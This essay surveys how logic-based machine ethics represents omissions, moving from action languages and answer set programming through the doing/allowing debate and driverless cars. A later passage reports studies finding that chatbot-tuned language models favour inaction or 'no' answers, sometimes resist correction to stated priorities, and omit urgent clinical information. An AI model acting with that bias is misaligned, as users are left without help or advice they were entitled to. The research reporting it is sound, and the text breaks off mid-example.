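# Forced and chosen omissions in logic-based machine ethics

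## Omissions and logic-based ethical reasoners

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Some of its programs, called logic-based ethical reasoners, use explicit rules in a formal logic. Given a description of a situation and a choice open to an artificial agent, a reasoner derives what would follow from that choice and applies a moral principle to the outcome. The standard examples are actions, such as diverting a runaway train. But people also blame one another for omissions, and to evaluate those, a reasoner needs a way to represent what an agent did not do.

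An agent omits an action when the state of the world allows the agent to perform it and the agent does not. A lifeguard who stays in the chair while a swimmer drowns omits a rescue, but one who is fifty miles away does not. Isaac Asimov's famous first law for robots, which comes from fiction, covers omissions because it forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) mention a physical robot that researchers programmed to follow Asimov's laws, but also note the criticism that the laws are flawed and have no scientific research behind them.

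Zhong and colleagues borrow a scale of ethical agents from the philosopher James Moor. A cash machine handles money honestly because its programmers built it that way, but nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent contains a representation of a moral principle and computes from it, much as a chess program computes from a representation of the board. Logic-based reasoners are meant to be explicit ethical agents. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) use "agent" to mean a technical object that takes in information from its environment and acts to change that environment, and they warn against reading the philosophers' notion of agency into the term.

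The main design problem is keeping the moral answer out of the description of the facts. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object to an earlier program for the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a train will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. That program labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional in the same rules that described the events, so the programmer had to make the moral judgement in advance and write a new program for every new case. They instead use an "entirely ethics-free model of the world" with a separate layer of ethical rules on top. The lower layer contains tracks, a train and the positions of people. A solver (the program that works out what the rules imply) tries two actions: switching the train to a side track, where it will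 kill one person, and pushing an onlooker off a bridge to stop the train. The upper layer contains the doctrine of double effect, which forbids, among other things, reaching a good effect by means of a bad one. From these two layers, the solver derives that only switching is permissible.

This layering makes omissions awkward to handle, because the ethical layer can evaluate only what the factual layer records. Its evaluation of an omission therefore depends heavily on how the factual layer treats an action that never happened.

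### States, events and traces

The basic unit is the fluent, a statement about the world whose truth can change over time, such as "the light is on". A state assigns true or false to every fluent. Each event has preconditions, which must be true for the event to be possible, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. Some events are actions, which an agent performs. Others are automatic events, which happen without an agent as soon as their preconditions hold.

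Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of someone who presses a light switch, overheats the wiring and starts a fire. A simplified version needs four fluents (the agent is at the switch, the light is on, the wiring is faulty, there is a fire) and two events.

| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | action | the agent is at the switch | the light is on |
| ignite | automatic event | the light is on, the wiring is faulty, there is no fire yet | there is a fire |

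A scenario is the list of actions that agents perform, each with its time. Here it has one entry, *press* at time 0. The trace is the sequence of states and events that follows from it:

$$S_0 \xrightarrow{\{press\}} S_1 \xrightarrow{\{ignite\}} S_2$$

In $S_0$ the agent is at the switch, the light is off, the wiring is faulty and nothing burns. In $S_1$ the light is on. That completes the preconditions of *ignite*, which occurs although no agent performs it, and in $S_2$ there is a fire. The general rule for getting from one state to the next is

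$$S_{t+1} = (S_t \setminus \overline{A_t}) \cup A_t$$

where $A_t$ contains the effects, of all events at time $t$, that were not already true, and $\overline{A_t}$ contains their opposites. In words: take out what the events have just made false, put in what they have just made true, and leave the rest alone. Leaving the rest alone is the principle of inertia. Nobody has to write a rule to the effect that the wiring is still faulty at time 2.

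Two details matter later for assigning responsibility. If the agent presses the switch while the light is already on, the press still occurs and appears in the trace, but $A_t$ is empty and the press has changed nothing. The fire is also a separate event, not an effect of pressing. If a programmer had listed fire among the effects of *press*, starting fires would be part of pressing a switch in every room and with any wiring, and a moral verdict on pressing would be based on that mistake.

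Each transition from one state to the next carries a set of events, so several events can occur concurrently. Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle at time 0. Either rock could hit at time 1, but a priority rule puts Suzy's first. Her rock shatters the bottle, so Billy's cannot hit it intact. Such rules determine which event occurs when two are possible but only one can happen.

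In the scenario with no entries, the agent stands at the switch and never presses it. The set of events at time 0 is empty, $S_1$ is identical to $S_0$, and no fire starts. Nothing in this trace represents *not pressing*, and the trace would be the same if pressing had been impossible. An omission appears in the trace only if someone adds rules to represent it, for instance by treating omissions as events.

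### Answer set programming and the word "not"

Programmers usually write these rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver returns every consistent set of conclusions from the rules. Researchers still build ethical reasoners with it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) applies it to the choice between telling the truth, lying and staying silent, which is an omission whenever the agent could have spoken.

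A one-line program is enough to show how it works:

`dark :- not pressed.`

The sign `:-` means "if", so the room is dark if "pressed" cannot be derived. To test a candidate set of conclusions, we first delete every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts. We then remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and compute the smallest set of conclusions that those rules require. The candidate is an answer set if it equals that smallest set.

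The candidate {dark} does not contain "pressed", so the rule reduces to the fact "dark". This gives back {dark}, so the candidate passes. The candidate {pressed} contradicts the condition "not pressed", so the rule is removed. No rule is left to support "pressed", and the candidate fails. The empty set also fails, because the rule then requires "dark". The program therefore has exactly one answer set, {dark}. Adding the fact `pressed.` makes {pressed} the only answer set.

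That last step could not happen in classical logic, where a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Berreby and colleagues chose a nonmonotonic logic because a verdict on a theft, for example, may have to change once extenuating circumstances become known.

Programs can also have many answer sets. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) use a rule that lets the agent perform at most one action at each time step and leaves open which one, if any. The solver returns one answer set for each possible scenario, including its consequences, and further rules can exclude the scenarios that a moral principle forbids.

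The same "not" is the obvious tool for writing that an agent failed to act, and the 2018 model includes "not performs" among its conditions for an omission. This condition is weak because it requires only that the program cannot derive that the agent acted. It takes a further inference to conclude that the agent did not act, and another to conclude that the agent decided not to act.

The first step is safe if the scenario is complete. In the semantics of Sarmiento and colleagues, an action occurs in the trace exactly when the scenario lists it, so a missing entry means that the action did not occur. But if the scenario comes from a robot's activity log that is missing ten minutes, "not performs" will hold of everything the robot did in those ten minutes. Answer set programming has a stronger negation, which holds only when the program can derive that something is false, but someone has to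 supply the facts for that derivation.

No form of negation lets a program infer "decided not to act" from "did not act". An agent that did not act may have considered the action and rejected it, never considered it, or issued a command that failed to reach the motor. All three cases produce the same answer set unless the programmer adds a separate statement about what the agent considered. Berreby and colleagues nonetheless class actions and omissions together as "volitions", which they gloss as "a decision made". Their rules do not justify that gloss, which rests on a convention that the predicate for performing an action represents the agent's free will and has no preconditions of its own, so its absence counts as a decision not to act. This convention seems reasonable for a planner that evaluates every available action at every step, but for most other machines it is an unchecked assumption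 about their internal workings.

Much of the technical material on omissions comes from the group around Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia at Sorbonne University in Paris. Their 2015 trolley program evaluated a single action at the start of the story. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divided the reasoner into models of action, causation, the good and the right, so that several moral theories could be run over the same facts. The 2018 model added omissions and plans with more than one action, but did not allow two actions at once. The *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), named for action, causality and ethics, added concurrency and multiple agents, which according to its abstract allow "precise modelling of omission". The work then turned mostly to causation. Sarmiento and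 colleagues adapted a definition of cause from tort law, though in 2023 Bourgne still listed the treatment of omissions as causes under future work. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) classifies cases in which more than one cause would have been enough on its own.

### A care robot with two arms

A care robot might be in a room with two frail residents, Ann and Ben, who lose their balance at the same moment. Steadying Ann, steadying Ben, and pressing an alarm to call the nurse are all urgent, and each takes one of the robot's two arms. Each task is an action whose precondition is that the person or button is within reach. The robot can perform any two of these actions in the same time step, but not all three. If everything is within reach, there are seven possible scenarios for the step: three pairs of actions, three single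 actions, and doing nothing.

Suppose first that Ben is behind a locked door. The precondition for steadying him fails, so that action is unavailable, and not performing it is not an omission, regardless of what the robot does with its arms.

Suppose Ben is now within reach, and the robot steadies Ann with one arm and presses the alarm with the other. Both arms were free when it acted, so steadying Ben was an available action that the robot omitted. The omission was forced because the robot had no third arm. A forced omission is the omission of an action that the agent could not have added to what it did at that moment.

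In the final case, the robot steadies Ann and leaves its other arm hanging. Not steadying Ben is now a chosen omission, because the robot could have steadied him at the same time.

| What the robot does | Steadying Ann | Steadying Ben | Pressing the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadies Ann and presses the alarm, Ben out of reach | performed | unavailable | performed |
| Steadies Ann and presses the alarm, Ben within reach | performed | forced omission | performed |
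| Steadies Ann only, Ben within reach | performed | chosen omission | chosen omission |
| Does nothing, Ben within reach | chosen omission | chosen omission | chosen omission |

In the third row, the robot could have used its free arm for Ben or for the alarm, but not for both. Each omission still counts as chosen because the definition considers each missing action separately. A model that allows only one action per time step cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because a robot that is steadying Ann can do nothing else in that step, whether or not it has a free arm.

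The labels "forced" and "chosen" are both narrower than they sound. An omission is "chosen" if the robot could have performed the action. The label is not evidence that the robot deliberated, for the same reason that "not performs" is not.

A forced omission can still be avoidable. In the second row, the robot could not have steadied Ben and also done the other two tasks, but it could have steadied him instead of doing one of them. Two of the three pairs of tasks open to it include steadying Ben. With only two arms, the robot had to leave one task undone, but Ben fell because it selected the other two. If the alarm could have waited five seconds, the people in the room would think Ben fell for nothing, but the omission would still be forced.

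## Doing and allowing harm, for people and for artificial agents

The care robot that steadied Ann and pressed the alarm let Ben fall but did not knock him over. Most people find it easier to excuse letting a harm happen than causing the same harm. Philosophers call this view the doctrine of doing and allowing. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes alone, reject it, and almost all of their opponents accept it in some form (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

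The philosopher Fiona Woollard illustrates the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two cases. Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he gets to a hospital soon. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and the only quick way past is to push it down a slope, where it will crush a man named Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. In both cases, Bob can survive only if Victor dies. Yet, as Woollard writes in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), it seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on.

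Doing harm differs from intending it. A driver who accidentally runs someone over has killed them, while a man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit a fortune intends a death that he only allows. Doing harm doesn't require certainty either, since a poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim. The definition should also leave out wrongness, because killing in self-defence is sometimes permissible and letting one's children starve is terribly wrong. If "doing" meant "wrongly doing", the doctrine would be true by definition, and the description of the facts given to a logic-based reasoner that used the word would already contain the moral answer.

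### Where the line falls

Philippa Foot, who devised the first trolley case in 1967, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm by starting such a sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or by failing to stop it. Foot connected this distinction to people's negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help.

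Philippa Foot used the distinction between doing and allowing harm to explain why two similar cases call for different choices. In the first, a judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people by framing and executing an innocent man. In the second, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer away from five people and into one. The judge is choosing between killing one and letting five die, so he must not execute the man. The driver will kill someone either way, so he should kill one rather than five. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. Like the judge, the bystander is choosing between killing one and letting five die, yet turning the trolley still seems permissible to most people.

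Diverting a harm that is already under way is awkward for Foot, but the distinction between doing and allowing still matters there. Frances Kamm imagines five people on each track. If turning the trolley were morally just like leaving it alone, the bystander could do either, but clearly the bystander must leave it alone. Diverting the trolley therefore needs a justification that standing by does not, though saving a greater number may provide one.

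Warren Quinn's 1989 account depends on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, and if it is a failure to prevent the harm, the agent allows it. Quinn made one exception, for a passenger on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. The passenger sees someone on the track and could pull the cord to stop the train, but leaves it alone because he wants to arrive in time. Quinn counts this as killing, because the train's movement is part of the passenger's plan. A passenger who left the cord alone for some unrelated reason, and who would not have minded if someone else had pulled it, would only be allowing the death. This exception is difficult for a formal reasoner to handle, because the two passengers can have exactly the same trace.

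Quinn also tried to explain why negative rights should take priority. He argued that if other people could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community rather than to him. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this supports giving some rights priority over others, but not negative rights in particular, since one could equally give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

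Jonathan Bennett's test is the closest to something a program could compute. An agent's relation to a harm is positive, roughly doing, if most of the ways the agent could have behaved at the time would not have led to the harm. Otherwise it is negative, roughly allowing. For example, someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else they might have done would have left it alive. If they instead fail to lift it out of the path of a car, they let it die, because almost anything else they might have done would also have left it on the road. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral weight of its own, since it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter. He thought people disapprove more of killing because killing is usually easier to avoid.

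A logic-based reasoner has a finite list of the agent's options, so it could count how many of them avoid the harm, but the result would depend on how the programmer wrote the list. Suppose the alarm is removed from the care robot's room, so that the robot can steady Ann, Ben, both or neither. Ben stays up in two of the four options, which is not most of them, so leaving him to fall counts as allowing harm. Now suppose the programmer lists a task for each arm separately, and each arm can hold Ann, hold Ben or do nothing. At least one arm holds Ben in five of the nine combinations, so leaving him to fall now counts as doing harm, even though the robot behaves in the same way. Bennett had in mind all the ways a body can move, which a programmer cannot change, but a program can count only the options on its list.

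The test also gives counterintuitive results for people. In one of Quinn's counterexamples, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off a bomb if Henry keeps perfectly still, and any movement will prevent it. By Bennett's count, Henry does harm by keeping still, but most people would say that he allows it. In Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire at the same moment if the first one hesitates. Most of what the first assassin could have done ends in the victim's death, so the test classes an ordinary shooting as allowing harm. Bennett replied to the Henry case that keeping still is so rarely the only route to a disaster that people have learned to treat stillness as allowing. That may be right about the psychology, but it doesn't address the assassin case, because the assassin moves.

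Woollard asked which facts can be part of Foot's sequences. A positive fact, such as the boulder rolling, is "substantial" and can be part of a sequence. A negative fact, such as there being no car in the way, is normally just a condition under which the sequence continues. When Bob pushes the boulder, an unbroken sequence of substantial facts leads from him to Victor's death. When he drives on, he is connected to the death only by the absence of his own car from the boulder's path, so he allows it. A negative fact can sometimes be part of a sequence, for example when the missing barrier belonged to the victim.

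Woollard's defence of the distinction rests on ownership, and unlike Quinn's it explains why these particular rights matter. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it, or if I have to type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it burdens me. Similarly, a person's body belongs to that person only if others may not use or damage it at will, which requires a constraint against doing harm, and cannot demand its use at will, which requires permission to allow harm. Neither protection is absolute, and Woollard thinks that someone personally involved in an emergency may have to make substantial sacrifices. She also treats a fact as substantial if it contradicts what everyone takes for granted. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that this appeal to normal presuppositions seems to leave out some clear cases of doing harm.

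### The two bathtubs

James Rachels attacked the doctrine in 1975 by comparing two cases, without analysing the distinction itself. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones was as bad as Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that typical killings are worse because of other things that usually come with them.

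Shelly Kagan also criticizes the doctrine, but he thought this argument was bad. It assumes that if a factor matters anywhere, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike, as if moral factors were weights to add up. Kagan called this the additive assumption. Factors might combine differently, so that one has no effect in some settings. And if a single pair were enough, Bob and the boulder would prove the opposite conclusion just as well.

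Quinn replied that the doctrine is about what can justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less justification to enter a home than an ordinary citizen does, but a police break-in without any justification is no better than a burglar's, and may be worse. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so their conduct can be equally bad even if killing is harder to justify than letting die.

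Others deny that Smith and Jones are morally equal. Kamm imagines that killing one of them could bring the boy back to life, and thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this but not Jones. Scott Hill argues that Rachels failed to match the cases, because Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could not have merely let him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and holds him under instead of leaving him to drown. He thinks this man is worse than either Smith or Jones.

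Kamm's answer depends on an intuition that many people won't share. Hill's point about options should be easier for a formal reasoner to use, because the reasoner's model already lists what was available to each agent. Kagan's and Quinn's replies are the strongest against Rachels, since they work even if Smith and Jones are equally bad. But they only defend the doctrine against this argument, and someone still has to explain why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

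### Switching off a respirator

So far, most cases of doing harm have been actions and most cases of allowing harm have been omissions. But removing a barrier to harm is an action that can seem to count as either. A doctor has just put a patient on a respirator when five more patients arrive, all of whom will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. Unplugging the respirator is an action, yet many people would say the doctor lets the first patient die. Another man sees his enemy jump from a burning building and pulls away the net that a firefighter has put there. He too only removes a barrier, but he seems to kill his enemy.

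Philosophers disagree about how to classify these cases. Quinn and Bennett count all removals of barriers as doing harm. Samuel Rickless counts them all as allowing harm, and thinks the enemy's malice distorts people's judgement about the net. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a third category. Jeff McMahan and Woollard count some as doing and others as allowing. For McMahan, removing a barrier is allowing harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs further help from the agent to keep working or has not yet started working. This test gives the expected results for the doctor and the enemy, but it has more difficulty with a hangman who owns the trapdoor on which his victim stands.

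A logic-based model's trace would not record who provided the respirator, so a program that applied McMahan's test would need extra fluents for that. Woollard's test needs fluents for ownership, and who owns a hospital respirator at a given moment depends partly on law and convention. A programmer can write the answer as a fact, but this makes the factual layer slightly less free of ethics than intended.

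An omission can also count as doing harm rather than allowing it. Foot pointed out that an actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. In a case of Bennett's, an agent finds himself sitting on another person's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he stays where he is until she suffocates. He does harm by omitting an available action, getting up.

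Whether an omission is forced or chosen is a separate question from whether the agent does or allows harm, because it depends on what else the agent did at that moment. Suppose the man sitting on the woman's chest is also holding a rope from which a third person hangs, and he can hold it only while seated. He could not have got up while holding the rope, so his omission is now forced. He is still crushing the woman rather than letting her die, though the need to hold the rope may justify it.

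| | Action | Chosen omission | Forced omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing harm | Bob pushes the boulder onto Victor | A man sits idle on someone's chest and does not get up | A man on someone's chest holds a rope, which he can do only while seated |
| Allowing harm | A doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others (on McMahan's view) | Jones watches his cousin drown | The care robot steadies Ann and presses the alarm, and Ben falls |

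A reasoner that represents concurrency can determine the column from which actions were available together. Determining the row requires different information, about how the harm came about and, on some accounts, whose things were involved.

### Driverless cars

The distinction between doing and allowing harm may not apply when the agent is a machine. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to people. Lightning, for example, does not violate the rights of a man it strikes. On their view, acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, which require consciousness, and machines are not conscious. The only moral facts about what a machine does would then concern outcomes, and the best machine would be one that minimised harm. Christian List, by contrast, thinks driverless cars have beliefs and desires in the sense that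 matters for agency, and that engineers could design them to be morally responsible.

Woollard argues that the constraint against doing harm can apply to driverless cars even if they are not agents. When an ordinary car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver freezes, people say the driver hit the pedestrian, although the driver made no movement. They treat the car as an extension of the driver, and Woollard thinks this is partly a convention. A society could broaden the convention so that some person counts as doing what a driverless car does, or it could treat the car as an agent in its own right.

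Woollard's main example is a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is stuck in the way. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay. If it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must obviously stop. One person dies either way, so a machine that only counted deaths would have no reason to prefer stopping. The simplest explanation for why the car must stop is that driving on would be doing harm, and the pedestrian has a right against that. This right comes from the pedestrian's ownership of her own body, which doesn't depend on what is driving the car.

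The permission to allow harm, by contrast, exists to protect the agent. Geoff Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks that requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding. Woollard asks who would bear that demand if the car is empty. The car does not have the kind of claim to its own body that a person has, and no human has to risk injury or death to intervene. The programmers must give the car an acceptable response to every situation, so in principle writing "intervene" is no more work than writing "do not intervene". In practice one could be harder to write than the other, and an owner might have to worry about lawsuits. But if society settled the legal and technical problems, it could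 reasonably make intervention a condition of letting such cars on the road. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible.

If that is right, a machine must still not do harm, but the main reason people may allow harm does not apply to it. Its omissions would then deserve closer scrutiny than a person's, which is a good reason to represent them properly. Passengers complicate this, because a car that puts itself in the way of a crash takes them along with it. They are protected by a constraint against having harm done to them. Kamm draws a similar distinction between defences of the doctrine. Those based on the victim's moral status seem to apply to machines, but those based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences.

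A more direct argument for discounting the distinction is that a programmed omission is something the designer did. An engineer wrote the rule in advance that the car should brake and do nothing more to save the crowd. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society contrasts this with a driver's bad split-second decision, which people may forgive because it was instinctive, an excuse programmers don't have. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves likewise find it hard to see how designing and deploying a machine that will kill someone could be less wrong than killing that person oneself.

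This argument shows that someone made a decision, but not that the decision was a doing of harm. A woman who decides in January not to give to famine relief in December chooses deliberately and well in advance, but she still only withholds help. Likewise, the engineer who wrote "brake" did not set the motorcycle skidding. Also, if every programmed response counted as the designer's doing, no machine could merely allow anything, and the designer would be killing people whichever rule they wrote. Every designer would then be in the position of Foot's trolley driver, who must kill one or kill five, and the answer would always be to program the intervention. People who make this argument usually want designers to be more careful about harm, so they may not want that result.

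Quinn's exception suggests a narrower version, in which designers do harm through a machine they control when they intend what it does. Woollard doubts that control and intention are enough. If a log is already rolling towards my enemy, and I could easily stop it but don't because I want him hurt, I have both control and a bad intention, but I still only allow the harm. She thinks it matters more whether people identify the agent with the object, and they haven't settled this for driverless cars. John Basl and Jeff Behrends add that these cars will use machine learning, so engineers will choose what to concentrate on in training and may write no rule about motorcyclists. A car may therefore make some omissions that nobody programmed.

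### Asimov's inaction clause

Asimov's First Law forbids allowing a human being to come to harm "through inaction" as strictly as it forbids doing harm. The care robot has three urgent tasks and two arms, so it cannot obey the law if leaving any task undone lets someone come to harm. All seven scenarios then break the law, including the three in which the robot does as much as it can. Doing nothing also breaks the law, and the law does not rank this as worse than doing as much as possible.

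The clause also sets no limit on the duty to prevent harm. Someone is always in danger somewhere, so a robot that took the clause literally would never finish any other job. People's duty is limited because they are sometimes permitted to allow harm. If Woollard is right that a machine has no such permission of its own, the limit on its duty must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the interests of the people who own it and depend on it.

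Asimov explored what happens without the clause in the story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Staff at a research station have to work near radiation for short periods, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so the manufacturer supplies some robots that are forbidden to injure people but not required to protect them. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was fast enough to catch it, and then not catch it. The drop is harmless as long as the robot means to catch the weight, and after that the robot only fails to act.

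Nathan Hanna gives an example with a human agent. In the morning the agent poisons a teapot from which someone will drink in the afternoon, and the agent can still warn the victim. Keeping quiet would not be a second killing. But Hanna thinks the agent would have to give the warning even if that meant not saving five strangers from drowning, whereas an agent would not ordinarily have to help one person instead of five. Keeping quiet is still less bad than doing harm. If an unconscious person blocked the only road to the victim, the agent would not be permitted to drive over that person to deliver the warning, even if five people were about to drink. An omission that follows the agent's own dangerous act therefore seems to fall somewhere between doing and allowing harm, and a reasoner that evaluated only the time step of the omission would miss this.

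### How language models treat inaction

Omissions also matter when people ask large language models for moral advice. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The best-known comparison with language models is by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study put 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to several models, which Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the other 13, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work, a moral rule conflicted with a calculation of costs and benefits. In these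 13, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people, whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule.

The effect was very large in some of the questions about helping others. One concerned a job that the person hates but that helps many people. A researcher can ask whether to quit, so that helping means changing nothing, or reword the question so that helping requires action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both versions. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none, so their apparent altruism was partly a bias toward the status quo.

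Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, repeated the comparison with reworded dilemmas and with everyday problems adapted from Reddit. They also found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no", while people had little or no such bias. These models could therefore give opposite advice depending on whether they were asked about doing something or refraining from it. On the Reddit problems, the bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the four models, compared with 4.6 in people.

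In a final study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only gone through pretraining, the first stage of learning from large amounts of text. Developers had fine-tuned another as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases, which suggests that chatbot training caused them, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

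In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test. They took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an earlier benchmark, used a language model to write each in two versions, and kept 218 dilemmas on which a panel of five simulated philosophers disagreed about the right outcome. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to put it down. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no". If a model answers "no" both times, its answers favor inaction regardless of the outcome, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

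Across the eight models in the main test, the average rate of omission bias was 30%, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini-2.0-flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Larger models showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. Gemini also answered "yes" to both versions 22.7% of the time, which is just as inconsistent as omission bias, so its low rate overstates its consistency.

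| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These rates are for dilemmas chosen because they are contentious. On random samples from the whole pool, the average for these five models fell from 16.6% to 7.5%. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which is not how people normally use them.

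A more serious weakness is that the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" means not acting in both versions of every dilemma. Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies in chatbots. The results for different prompts are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Lee and colleagues told the eight main models to think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, while the rate of acting in both versions rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking first for a general moral principle lowered average omission bias to 20.7%, but raised it to 89.6% in the small Llama model. Asking models to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma raised the average to 56.7%.

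It also tests action against omission, not doing against allowing. In some of the dilemmas, the agent has already scheduled a bank transfer or drafted a message and must decide whether to cancel it. The transfer case has the same structure as the poisoned teapot. Letting the transfer go through is an omission at that moment, but it would be strange to say that the agent merely allowed the payment.

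*CORDA* (2026) is a benchmark in which the prompt gives the model an explicit order of priorities, such as minimising total harm. Models followed these priorities more readily when a lever caused the harm than when they had to approve killing someone for a transplant. Every model had cases in which it could not be corrected, ranging from 14.0% to 27.4% across models. Pulling the lever and taking the organs are both ways of doing harm, so the difference concerns how direct the harm is. A model could be more averse to direct harm without distinguishing between doing and allowing harm.

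In medicine, doctors can check the consequences of omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of clinical consultations that includes the harm of doing nothing as a point of comparison. It tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools and found a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A model may leave out an urgent test because it never identified the test as an option, so these omissions don't show a preference for inaction.

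*IatroBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the difference by comparing the information a model has with what it tells the user, and by scoring harm from statements separately from harm from omissions. Harm from statements was low for most models, ranging from 0.09 for GPT-5.2 to 0.61 for Mistral, but the two scores rank the models differently. This may be because developers penalise harmful statements in training but rarely penalise omissions. The evidence for this is weak so far. Before collecting their data, the researchers predicted that more intensive safety training would go with a larger gap between the information a model has and the advice it gives, but they found almost no correlation (0.10).

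These medical omissions are easier to classify than the care robot's because of concurrency. A robot with both arms full can't take on a third task, but a written answer nearly always has room for another sentence, so when a model leaves out a warning it could have given, the omission is usually a chosen one.

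## Inaction as a single "do nothing" option

The simplest way to represent inaction in a logic-based reasoner is to add it to the agent's list of options. The programmer writes "do nothing" next to "throw the switch" and gives it effects as if it were an action. Two lines are enough to represent the trolley problem this way.

| Option | Stated effect |
|---|---|
| throw the switch | one person dies |
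| do nothing | five people die |

The program can now apply a rule that selects the option with fewer deaths. It does not need a definition of an omission, a theory of causes, or a representation of the trolley.

### From a decision to five deaths

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, work through the trolley problem in almost this form. Their state contains two facts: $f_5$, the five people on the main track are alive, and $f_1$, the person on the side track is alive. A bar over a fact means that the people in question are dead. One function gives the event that follows from each decision, and another gives the state that follows from each event:

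$$\text{Event}(\text{do nothing}) = \text{train hits five people}$$

$$\text{Consequence}(\text{train hits five people}, [f_5, f_1]) = [\bar{f_5}, f_1]$$

Moving the switch leads to $[f_5, \bar{f_1}]$ in the same way.

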